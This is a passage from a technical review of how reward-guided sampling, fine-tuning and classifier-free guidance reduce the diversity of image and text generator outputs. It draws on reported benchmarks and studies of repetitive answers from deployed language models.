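The later two copies split, the more alike they turn out. In the earlier example, a generator can produce only two images, −1 and 1, with equal probability. If two copies split at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, when the picture is almost pure noise, they end as the same image 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two independent samples. If they split at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, they match more than 99% of the time. Across many runs, −1 and 1 still appear equally often, so the loss of diversity is visible only when images from the same run are compared.

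Splitting early preserves variety, but early reward estimates are unreliable. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, recommend using the estimates only once their correlation with the final reward reaches about 0.6. For SD1.5, they say this happens at about step 40 of 100.

Their results also show that FK steering did worse than best-of-4 when copies could not drift apart. They ran both methods with two samplers, one that adds fresh noise at each step and one that doesn't. With fresh noise, FK steering's best image had an average ImageReward of 0.826 on SD1.5, compared with 0.742 for best-of-4. Without it, FK steering scored 0.636 and best-of-4 scored 0.682. The ranking also reversed on SDXL. Copies stay identical without fresh noise, which leaves fewer different candidates to choose from. The samplers also used different numbers of steps,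 but this doesn't explain why the ranking changed.

Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, try to improve the early estimates. At each checkpoint, their method, TRAILMIX, takes a few coarse denoising steps from every particle to make a rough preview, which it then scores. It selects just strongly enough for the weighted average score to reach a target, so easy prompts get little steering.

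With SDXL and four particles, TRAILMIX scored 69.4 out of 100 on GenEval, about the same as best-of-8 at 69.2. It needed 928 network evaluations per prompt, compared with 1,600 for best-of-8, but called the reward model 12 times instead of 8. FK steering scored 61.4 in the same test, below best-of-4 at 63.0, so particle methods don't always beat simple selection.

Gourabathina and colleagues note that copies share an intermediate state and may produce similar images. TRAILMIX returns only the best image, so the user never sees this similarity within a batch.

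### Three ways to return several images

Someone who wants four good images of the astronaut can run best-of-n four times, take the top four from one pool of samples, or keep all four samples left at the end of a particle run. With the same generator and reward model, these methods can produce sets that differ greatly in variety.

Separate runs are independent, so the images are alike only to the extent that the reward favours one kind. Four best-of-4 runs need 16 samples. Taking the top four from a single pool of 16 gives higher rewards, on average 1.20 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.03 if rewards follow a bell curve. But those four images are more likely to be alike, because they come from one ranking. Suppose 20% of the base model's images show the unicorn rearing up, and the reward model always scores those higher. A best-of-4 run then returns one 59% of the time. Four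 separate runs all return the same kind of image, rearing or not, in 15% of cases, compared with 43% for the top four of the pool.

Images in a pool have no common ancestor, so any extra similarity comes from the reward scoring certain kinds of images higher. Surviving particles can be alike for that reason and also because they share an ancestor.

Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison for SD1.5 on the GenEval prompts. They measure diversity as the average distance between the CLIP embeddings of a prompt's four images. BoNG (Best-of-N Guidance) is their method. They did not test the methods in the last two rows as ways to return four images, so for those rows the reward is the average for the winner of one run, and the time is four times a single run's.

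| How four images are produced | Samples denoised | Time (seconds) | Mean ImageReward | CLIP diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary samples | 4 | 7.1 | −0.001 | 0.313 |
| Top four of five | 5 | 8.8 | 0.180 | not reported |
| All four survivors of FK steering | 4 | 8.2 | 0.641 | 0.155 |
| All four images from BoNG | 4 | 8.1 | 0.506 | 0.224 |
| Winners of four best-of-4 runs | 16 | about 28 | 0.742 | not reported |
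| Winners of four FK runs | 16 | about 33 | 0.826 | not reported |

Keeping all the survivors of FK steering halved the diversity. Their rewards also varied less. The best of four ordinary samples scored 0.74 above the average of the four, but the best survivor scored only 0.19 above the survivors' average.

Separate best-of-4 runs would give a higher mean reward than the FK survivors, and their outputs would share no ancestry, but they would take about 3.4 times the computation. Their outputs would probably also be more varied, though this is untested. A limited search found no per-prompt diversity score for repeated best-of-n on images, and Kirk and colleagues' study of text has the same gap.

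Singhal and colleagues also experimented with text diffusion models, which remove noise from a passage instead of writing it token by token. They returned only the best text from each run, so the texts they compared had no shared ancestry. When they rewarded fluency, as judged by GPT-2, FK steering with four particles reached a perplexity of 11.0 and best-of-8 reached 11.2 (lower values mean more predictable text). The share of distinct two-word sequences was 73% for FK steering and 74% for best-of-8, compared with 83% for the unsteered model. These results suggest that, without shared ancestry, the two methods lose about the same variety at about the same reward. However, the share of distinct sequences measures only variety in wording, and fluent text naturally reuses common phrases.

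### Steering without copying

BoNG keeps every particle and pulls the weaker ones towards the current leader, so it combines selection with guided sampling. At a few chosen steps, it finds the particle whose estimated finished image $\hat x_0$ has the highest reward. It then adds the term

$$\frac{s}{\sigma_t^2}\left(\hat x_0^{\text{best}} - \hat x_0^{\,i}\right)$$

to the denoising direction of every other particle $i$. Here $s$ is the strength of the pull and $\sigma_t$ is the current noise level. The particles never become exact copies, but they do move towards the same image.

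In the table, BoNG's images are 45% more varied than the FK survivors, but their reward is lower. Kim and colleagues also tested BoNG over longer stretches of the denoising process. With a weak pull over 25 steps, BoNG matched FK steering's mean ImageReward of 0.641, and its diversity was 0.176, about 14% higher than FK steering's 0.155. This setting needed five times as many rounds of scoring as FK steering.

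Kim and colleagues argue that their main experiments avoid particle collapse, citing a test in which using BoNG for four steps raised the reward without reducing diversity. But that test used a strength of 1, at which the reward rose only from −0.001 to 0.019. Their main experiments on SD1.5 used a strength of 6, which lowered diversity from 0.313 to 0.224. A strength of 3 gave nearly the same reward as a strength of 6 (0.490 compared with 0.506) and higher diversity (0.255).

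Universal Guidance, which follows the gradient of the reward during sampling, had a diversity of 0.461 in the same tests, well above the base model's. Its GenEval score fell from 0.426 to 0.364, so at least some of the added variety came from images that didn't match the prompt.

### Particle sampling against fine-tuned generators

These measurements compare sampling methods with one another. A comparison with fine-tuning also requires a fine-tuned generator with a similar reward. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, report that their particle method, DAS, matches or exceeds the rewards of fine-tuning while preserving diversity. DAS uses tempering, which applies the reward weakly at first and more strongly as the image becomes clearer.

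Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, tested DAS alongside several fine-tuned versions of SD1.5. They used 40 prompts for common animals and the LAION aesthetic score as the reward. They checked quality with ImageReward, which was not used in training. LPIPS-A is the average LPIPS distance over all pairs of images, including pairs from different prompts. The results are averages over three random seeds.

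| Method | Aesthetic score | LPIPS-A | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS, weights unchanged | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV with search | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DAV-KL with search | 8.66 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

DRaFT and DAS reached the same aesthetic score, but LPIPS-A fell by 29% under DRaFT and not at all under DAS. The equal scores were a coincidence, since Lee and colleagues used DRaFT's last checkpoint before what they judged to be over-optimisation. Its ImageReward had already dropped far below the base model's. The result doesn't depend on this pair, because DDPO, TDPO and DAV-KL had lower rewards than DAS and also produced less varied images.

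LPIPS-A barely measures variety within a prompt. If the evaluation used the 40 prompts equally often, fewer than 2.5% of the pairs came from the same prompt, so DAS could have returned one fixed image for each prompt and lost only about 2.5% of its score. The table is therefore good evidence that DRaFT made images of different animals more alike, for example by repeating backgrounds, and that DAS did not. It does not show whether several DAS images of the same animal share ancestors.

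*Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes DAS as one of a family of particle methods that use the reward's gradient to move each particle, as well as weighting and resampling the particles. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of selection, but it does favour changing the sampling process over changing the model's weights. In the DRIFT experiments, too, a sampling method that left the weights unchanged kept far more variety than GRPO.

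### Training on what a search finds

Lee and colleagues' own method, DAV, trains a generator on the results of a search. In each round, the search generates candidates at every denoising step and favours those with high estimated rewards. The generator is then trained to make the steps that led to the chosen images more probable. The training minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises the generator for missing any kind of image that the search found.

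DAV still reduced LPIPS-A by 18%. One reason may be that each search starts from the generator the previous round produced, so the reward's effect accumulates. If every round reached its target exactly, and early and late steps counted equally, ten rounds would have the same effect as one round with ten times the weight on the reward. Forward KL can preserve only the variety that the search still finds. DAV-KL, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, reduced LPIPS-A by 11%.

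Lee and colleagues also ran the search on the finished generators (last two rows of the table). The aesthetic score rose from 8.04 to 9.18 for DAV and from 6.99 to 8.66 for DAV-KL, while LPIPS-A did not change and ImageReward hardly changed. In this experiment, training reduced variety across the set of images, and further search at sampling time raised the aesthetic score without reducing variety any further.

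### Repeated claims and matched comparisons

Several papers on particle methods say that fine-tuning reduces diversity, but they are often describing earlier work, so their statements are not independent confirmations. Yoon and colleagues attribute the finding to the DAS paper, and Gourabathina and colleagues cite two other studies. Singhal and colleagues call fine-tuning prone to mode collapse, but their main comparison with fine-tuned generators covers reward and prompt accuracy, not diversity. Kim and colleagues measured diversity in their BoNG study, but only for sampling methods.

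The search found figures comparing the variety of a particle method with that of fine-tuned generators only in the DAS paper and in Lee and colleagues' study. DAS and DRaFT matched on reward in Lee and colleagues' study, but only by chance. None of the comparisons described here gives the methods equal total computation for training and sampling. Kim and colleagues' comparison comes closest, since BoNG and FK steering took almost the same time to produce four images, but neither method involves training.

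Whether fine-tuning or selection takes less compute depends on how many images people generate. On SD1.5, Singhal and colleagues needed 2.4 seconds for an ordinary image and 8.1 seconds for a run with four particles. If each run returns one image, the extra 5.7 seconds add up to 32 GPU-hours after about 20,000 images, which is as long as one training run took in Jena and colleagues' experiments. This estimate is rough because the models and hardware differ. Returning all four surviving images would remove most of the extra time per image, but those images may share ancestors.

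## Guidance and its cost to image diversity

Raising the scale of classifier-free guidance tends to make images for the same prompt more alike, even though guidance changes no weights. Keeping the weights fixed therefore does not guarantee variety. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, however, a method that steered sampling kept images of different animals as varied as the base model's, while every fine-tuned generator lost variety.

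### What the guidance scale does

One can rearrange the guidance formula to separate out the effect of the prompt $z$:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,t,z) + (w-1)\left[\epsilon(x_t,t,z)-\epsilon(x_t,t)\right].$$

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the noise prediction. At $w = 5$, the sampler adds four times this difference to the ordinary prediction. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) obtained both predictions from one network by deleting the class label from some training examples.

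They took the idea from an earlier method that steers images with a separate classifier. In ideal form, both methods aim at

$$\tilde p(x \mid z) \propto p(x \mid z)\,p(z \mid x)^{w-1},$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ belongs to prompt $z$. This is a tilted distribution. The reference model is the unguided generator, the reward is $\log p(z \mid x)$, and $\beta$ is $1/(w-1)$, or about 0.15 at the common scale of 7.5. A picture with the unicorn at the centre matches its prompt more clearly than one with the unicorn half hidden behind a rock, so a larger scale makes central unicorns more common.

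A one-dimensional example shows how the narrowing arises. Suppose images in general follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4, and images for one prompt follow a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1. At guidance scale $w$, the ideal guided distribution has variance $1/(0.75w + 0.25)$. When $w = 5$, the variance is 0.25 and the mean is 1.25, so the images vary less and lie further from the general average than they would with the prompt alone. The narrowing occurs because images for the prompt vary less than images in general. If both variances were 1, guidance would move the mean and leave the variance unchanged.

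### Measurements, old and new

Ho and Salimans varied the guidance scale from 1 (no guidance) to 5 on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and generated 50,000 images at each setting. Their paper numbers these strengths from 0 to 4. For images of 64 by 64 pixels, FID improved from 1.80 without guidance to 1.55 at a scale of 1.1, then worsened to 26.2 at a scale of 5. The Inception score rose from 54 to 260 over the full range. This score is high when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the whole set covers many classes.

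Neither the Inception score nor FID directly measures variety within a class. A generator that produced one fixed, recognisable picture per class could have an excellent Inception score. FID also worsens when the average image changes, and Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided images had saturated colours, which could account for some of the change in FID. Their sample images show the loss of variety more directly, because the malamutes look increasingly alike as guidance grows.

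Recent figures for flow-matching models show the gain in accuracy more clearly than the loss of variety. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rises from 0.24 at a guidance scale of 1.0 to 0.59 at 3.0 and 0.63 at 4.5. Most images at a scale of 1.0 therefore get at least part of the prompt wrong, and any extra variety among them may come partly from these errors.

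*Letting Trajectories Spread* (2025) measured variety directly in Stable Diffusion 3.5, using MS-SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at matching positions in two images. Average dissimilarity was 88.4% at a guidance scale of 3, 89.3% at 5 and 89.6% at 7.5. These differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty, so they show no loss of variety. But two pictures of the same dog in slightly different positions can differ a lot on this measure, and guidance was already strong at the lowest scale tested.

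### Guidance by reward gradients

A sampler can also follow a reward directly. At each step it estimates the finished image $\hat x_0$ from the current noisy one, scores the estimate, and calculates the gradient, which is the direction of change in the noisy image that would raise the score fastest. It then adds this gradient to the usual denoising direction. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) notes that any differentiable function can supply the gradient, such as a CLIP score or an object detector.

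Whether ideal guidance of this kind reduces variety depends on the shape of the reward. Let the base model produce a number $x$ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiply its density by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$:

| Reward | $\beta$ | Mean after tilting | Variance after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r(x) = ax$ | any | $a/\beta$ | 1 |
| $r(x) = -x^2/2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $r(x) = x^2/4$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |

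A linear reward keeps rising with $x$, so guidance of any strength shifts the whole distribution without changing its width. The second reward peaks at 0 and pulls everything towards that value. The third is highest at the extremes and doubles the variance. If $x$ were brightness, rewarding brighter pictures would leave their brightness as varied as before, while rewarding one particular brightness would make it more uniform. Real brightness has an upper limit, so as guidance increased, even the first reward would eventually make the images more alike in brightness.

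Zhai and colleagues show that reward gradients can pull images far from the prompt, using direct noise optimisation (DNO). When the prompt specified a fly and the reward was for aesthetic appeal, DNO produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. When the reward was for darkness, it produced almost completely black images and omitted a white cat specified in the prompt. Near-black pictures look much the same whatever the prompt, so across-prompt diversity must fall in this case.

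DNO limits how far the noise can move. Zhai and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee that the images stay close to the base model's distribution, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their method, MIRA, penalises an estimate of how far the images have moved from that distribution. People preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons, which suggests that the images were better but does not show that they were more varied.

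### Why practical guidance misses its target

To sample from a tilted distribution exactly, the sampler would need the gradient of

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\beta} \mid x_t\right],$$

an average over all the finished images that could have produced the current noisy image $x_t$. Practical reward guidance scores a single estimate instead and uses the gradient of $r(\hat x_0)/\beta$. The two agree if the reward is linear and the base model is Gaussian, but not if the reward curves.

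For the unit bell curve with reward $-x^2/2$ and $\beta = 1$, the correct pull on a noisy value $x_t$ is $-\bar\alpha_t x_t/(2-\bar\alpha_t)$, while the practical pull is $-\bar\alpha_t x_t$. The practical pull is nearly twice as strong as it should be at the start of sampling and becomes correct only at the end. With many small steps, a deterministic sampler finishes with a variance of 0.37 and one that adds fresh noise finishes with 0.43, but the variance should be 0.50.

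Classifier-free guidance has a similar problem. It combines the predictions for two noisy distributions, but the result is not the prediction for a noisy version of the ideal guided distribution. The next table uses the earlier example, in which images in general have variance 4 and images for the prompt have variance 1.

| Guidance scale | Ideal variance | Variance with fresh noise | Variance without fresh noise |
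|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.004 |

These figures assume perfect predictions and a very large number of steps, so the error comes from the method, not from a badly trained network. In this example, practical guidance removes much more variety than sampling exactly from the tilted distribution would, and the choice of sampler matters as much as the scale. Real images form many clusters of different shapes, so the size of the error will differ for them.

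Trained networks add another error. Ho and Salimans point out that a network's predictions need not be the gradient of any function. The guided direction may therefore not correspond to any classifier or reward. Particle methods can correct some of these errors by reweighting the samples, which plain guidance does not do.

### Keeping variety under guidance

The simplest remedy is to apply guidance during only some of the steps. Leaving the early steps unguided lets different seeds settle on different layouts, as Annealed Importance Guidance also does. In the one-dimensional example, a deterministic sampler at a scale of 3 finishes with a variance of 0.22 when it applies guidance only while $\bar\alpha_t$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, compared with 0.06 when it applies guidance at every step.

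Bhat and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in practice. They generated eight images for each GenEval prompt with FLUX.1-dev, a widely used flow model, at a guidance scale of 3.5.

| Sampling method | Vendi score | DreamSim distance | CLIPScore (prompt match) | Latency (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.77 | 0.27 | 32.43 | 1.59 |
| Guidance over a limited interval | 2.88 | 0.28 | 32.46 | 1.59 |
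| Particle guidance | 3.16 | 0.31 | 32.22 | 2.94 |
| Feature self-guidance | 3.57 | 0.40 | 32.05 | 1.70 |
| Group Inference, 8 of 128 | 3.61 | 0.37 | 32.37 | 4.55 |

The limited interval raised the Vendi score by 4% without slowing generation or reducing prompt match. On a second set of prompts, DPG-Bench, it raised the score from 2.35 to 2.49. Bhat and colleagues tested only one setting, so a different interval might do better. They also don't report results for FLUX.1-dev without guidance, so it is unclear how much of its low variety comes from guidance. If the model's weights favour a few compositions, changing when guidance applies can restore only a little variety.

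Bhat and colleagues' method, feature self-guidance, uses guidance to increase variety. In the first fifth of the denoising process, it pushes the network's internal representations of the eight images apart, then passes them through the same layer again to keep them realistic. Group Inference achieves slightly more variety by selection, keeping the eight most varied and faithful candidates out of 128. Selection therefore need not reduce variety if the selection criterion includes it. *SPARKE* (2025) instead follows the gradient of a diversity score, and reports that images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 then stay varied even at high guidance scales.

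The condition-annealed diffusion sampler (CADS) adds fading noise to the prompt's embedding, as DRIFT does during training, but only when generating images. The first steps therefore follow a noisy version of the prompt and the last steps follow the original. When Liu and colleagues compared CADS with DRIFT, CADS raised DreamSim distance from 0.748 to 0.781 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.647 to 0.687 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The normalised PickScore reward fell from 0.265 to 0.232 and from 0.173 to 0.157, respectively.

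With too much noise, the prompt stops having an effect, and most of the added variety is useless. In Bhat and colleagues' DPG-Bench test, CADS reached a Vendi score of 7.05 for eight images, close to the maximum of 8, but CLIPScore dropped from 33.7 to 17.6.

*Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) presents DivIn, a method that changes only the starting noise. DivIn raised a diffusion model's Vendi score from 2.505 to 2.593, and the images matched their prompts about as well as before. Combining DivIn with CADS produced more variety than CADS alone.

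Autoguidance replaces the prediction made without a prompt with one from a weaker version of the generator, such as a smaller or less trained one. Both versions receive the same prompt, and the sampler moves away from the weaker one's prediction. This is meant to remove the weaker model's mistakes without moving away from everything that other prompts might produce. In the one-dimensional example, if the weaker model's images for the prompt had variance 1.2, a deterministic sampler at a scale of 3 would finish with a variance of 0.69, compared with 0.06 for ordinary guidance. A limited search found no measurements of per-prompt diversity under autoguidance in current text-to-image models, so its practical benefit for diversity remains uncertain.

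### When training and guidance change together

Han and colleagues' results show how much the guidance scale can affect a comparison between training methods. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs of preferred and rejected images. FlowDPO is the flow-matching version of Diffusion-DPO, and FlowCPO is their own method. The table gives PickScore after training on a mixture of three preference scores, averaged over five runs for the fine-tuned models.

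| Guidance scale | Base model | FlowDPO | FlowCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20.51 | 20.72 | 22.48 |
| 3.0 | 22.28 | 22.76 | 22.94 |
| 4.5 | 22.34 | 22.89 | 22.67 |

At a guidance scale of 1.0, FlowCPO improves on the base model by 1.97 and FlowDPO by 0.21. At 4.5, FlowCPO's gain falls to 0.33 and FlowDPO's rises to 0.55. Raising the base model's scale from 1.0 to 4.5 adds 1.83, more than either training method adds at 4.5. If a fine-tuned model were sampled at 4.5 and its base model at 1.0, most of the apparent gain from training would come from guidance.

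Strong guidance can also harm a fine-tuned model even when it helps the base model. When Han and colleagues trained FlowCPO for GenEval, raising the guidance scale from 3.0 to 4.5 lowered its GenEval score from 0.84 to 0.82 and its ImageReward from 1.00 to 0.92, while both scores rose for the base model. One likely reason is that the training images were already made with strong guidance. For each prompt, Han and colleagues generated 16 images with the base model at a scale of 4.5 and kept the best and worst as a pair. A model trained on these images learns some of the effect of guidance along with the preferences, so sampling it with strong guidance applies that effect again.

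The same mistake can distort measurements of variety. Suppose fine-tuning halves the variance in the one-dimensional example, from 1.00 to 0.50. If a researcher samples the fine-tuned model at a scale of 1 and the base model at 3, using fresh noise, the base model's variance is 0.27, so fine-tuning appears to have increased variety. If fine-tuning had no effect but the researcher swapped the two scales, fine-tuning would appear to have removed 73% of the variance.

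Some published comparisons change both the weights and the guidance. Sorokin and colleagues did so when they switched between models, so we cannot credit the variety they recovered to the base weights alone. Liu and colleagues trained with guidance scales of 5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Guidance at those scales probably already reduces the base model's variety, so the drop under GRPO would add to that loss.

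Using one fixed guidance scale removes the mismatch but may still favour one model, as the reversal between FlowDPO and FlowCPO shows. Comparing the models at equal quality avoids this problem. FlowCPO has a PickScore of 22.48 without guidance, slightly above the base model's 22.34 at a scale of 4.5. If FlowCPO's unguided images were also more varied than the base model's guided ones, fine-tuning would preserve more variety at that quality, even if it loses variety when both models use the same scale.

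## Observations of deployed text and image generators

Most people use generators whose makers publish no untuned version for comparison. Researchers can still sample these systems to see how varied their outputs are on real prompts. They can also check whether systems from different companies give similar outputs, which isn't possible in controlled experiments on one model family at a time. But sampling a finished product seldom reveals why its outputs are alike.

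### Ten answers to the same prompt

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models from five companies in *NoveltyBench*. They wrote 100 prompts and took another 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations. Each model answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. A classifier then grouped two answers together if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names counted as one answer.

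The utility score combines variety with quality. A reward model rates each new answer from 1 to 10, repeats count as zero, and each answer has 0.8 times the weight of the one before. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
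| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Larger models in a family often gave fewer distinct answers. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most, but its utility was below GPT-4o's, which means much of its variety came from poor answers. Gemma 2 2B scored higher than Gemma 2 27B on both distinct answers and utility. The classifier agreed with human labels on either 79% or 71% of test pairs (the paper gives both figures), so small differences between models mean little. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested.

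Eight of the researchers answered the 100 handwritten prompts themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most of the models. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers shown in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. This compares eight people with one model sampled repeatedly, and Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked the same question many times would probably repeat the same answer. Repetition matters if a model serves many people who would otherwise have made different choices, but a user who wants consistent advice may prefer it.

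### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. They drew 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They measured the cosine similarity between the answers' sentence embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases.

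Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. This makes them more similar than random answers to different requests, whose similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 makes 0.8 look very high. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on responses from 43 of the original models. They identified pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, using a language model's labels in one test and clusters of embeddings in another. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 with labels and 0.72 with clusters. The lower between-model averages in *Artificial Hivemind* are therefore about what we would expect from answers with different ideas.

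Some extra similarity remained. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with the 61% that Jiang and colleagues report for a sampling method meant to increase variety. The comparison is rough because they describe the 61% as a share of pairs, but their chart shows averages for each request.

Labels give clearer evidence than embeddings that the models share ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues took answers to a prompt asking for a metaphor involving time and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from the 43 models, 90.2% compared time to a river, so two answers drawn at random would both do so about 81% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* describes two clusters, rivers and weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of these answers.

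The researchers also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of their answers about time used a river. The two pools contain different kinds of model and answered slightly different prompts, so the lower figure doesn't show that newer models give more varied answers. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics. Across all 12, the most common idea still accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

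Neither study establishes whether people would give more varied answers to these requests. People have long compared time to a river, so a model could favour rivers because people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

### Asking for something different

A model that usually gives one answer may still be able to give others. Dierking and colleagues call a narrow range of answers to neutral prompts "default collapse" and treat the ability to give another view on request as a separate property. For example, a recipe assistant that suggests meat by default is still useful to a vegan if it suggests vegan recipes when asked.

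In *NoveltyBench*, telling models to give unique answers or paraphrasing the prompt increased variety only a little. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one increased it much more. With this method, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers. The same weights could therefore still produce varied answers that rarely appeared in independent samples.

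Schaeffer and colleagues got a weaker result by rewording the request for a metaphor. The strongest wordings lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. They used these results to dispute the claim in one version of *Artificial Hivemind* that developers need to solve the problem in training. Another version recommends changes to both training and sampling.

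### People writing with a model

When people write with a model, their own ideas might offset its lack of variety. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) tested this with 38 hired writers and 300 short argumentative essays. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, all on different topics. When working with a model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. Writers used the two models about equally, and each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

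| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of main points between essays on the same topic | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of main points that were distinct (one of four clustering settings) | 79% | 78% | 74% |

Essays written with InstructGPT had a similarity score 8% higher than essays written alone, a small but statistically significant difference. The 3% increase with GPT-3 was not significant. The test treats the essays' scores as independent, although the similarity of each pair of essays counts toward both essays' scores. A different kind of test, on the share of distinct main points, also found that the InstructGPT essays were less varied.

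The extra similarity came mainly from text that InstructGPT supplied. The five continuations in its menus were also more alike, with an average word-overlap score of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3. The text that writers typed themselves was no more uniform with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. Padmakumar and He caution that repeated use over a longer period might change how people write.

This study is unusual because OpenAI offered access to a base model, davinci, alongside the tuned text-davinci-003. But text-davinci-003 descended from a newer base model than davinci, so part of the difference may come from earlier training rather than preference fine-tuning.

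### Commercial image generators

A limited search found no study that measured per-prompt diversity in a current commercial image generator. The closest evidence is in *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how generators depict abstract concepts, which shows three GPT-Image-2 pictures each of marriage and freedom. Rings and hearts recur in the marriage pictures, and open arms or released birds recur in the freedom pictures. Other generators depicted the same concepts differently, so the prompts didn't require these motifs. The six pictures were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common the repetition is.

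*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that Midjourney, a commercial generator, often responded to ambiguous or unfamiliar prompts with one of a few "default images", such as a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The same image appeared for unrelated prompts, and adding a style to the prompt changed the image's appearance but not its subject. Ordinary prompts give the generator more information, so these results may overstate the repetition that most users see.

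In an early, informal note, *Generative AI mode collapse* (undated), the writer Gwern Branwen blames preference learning for diversity loss in text and images. He writes that a casual user comparing OpenAI's DALL·E 2 with its successor, DALL·E 3, notices the better quality but can see the loss of variety only across many images. The note contains no measurements, and preference training is not the only difference between the two generators. OpenAI also trained DALL·E 3 largely on detailed captions written by another model.

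### Loops of images and captions

Another way to look for favoured images is to have one model draw a picture, another describe it, and the first draw the description, many times over. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, did this with two open models, Stable Diffusion XL for the pictures and LLaVA for captions of up to 50 words. They ran 100 varied prompts at each of seven caption temperatures, making 700 loops of 100 rounds each. The loops ended in a few recurring kinds of picture, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and ornate interiors.

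Hintze and colleagues count 12 motifs, but this number is uncertain. They grouped the final captions with an algorithm that divides any set into clusters, and chose the number of clusters by a rule of thumb. The rule gave 12 clusters for the captions from all temperatures combined, but between 14 and 20 for the captions from single temperatures. The combined set cannot really have fewer kinds of caption than one of its parts.

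A loop can also turn a tendency too small to notice in ordinary use into a dominant one. Suppose each round turns 2% of scenes without a lighthouse into lighthouses and 1% of lighthouses into something else. If no loop starts with a lighthouse, 2% show one after the first round and about 63% after 100. Someone who makes one picture from one prompt would see only the 2% rate.

Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with four image generators and four captioning models. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much captions changed from round to round, while the choice of generator explained only 0.2%. This measure compares captions, so it may miss changes in the pictures that the captioner doesn't describe. Even so, the result gives little reason to attribute the loss of diversity to the image generator, let alone to preference fine-tuning. They suspect the cause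 is the training data, in which stock photographs and tourist pictures may be common. They also sampled the images at a guidance scale of 7.5, which can also make images more alike.

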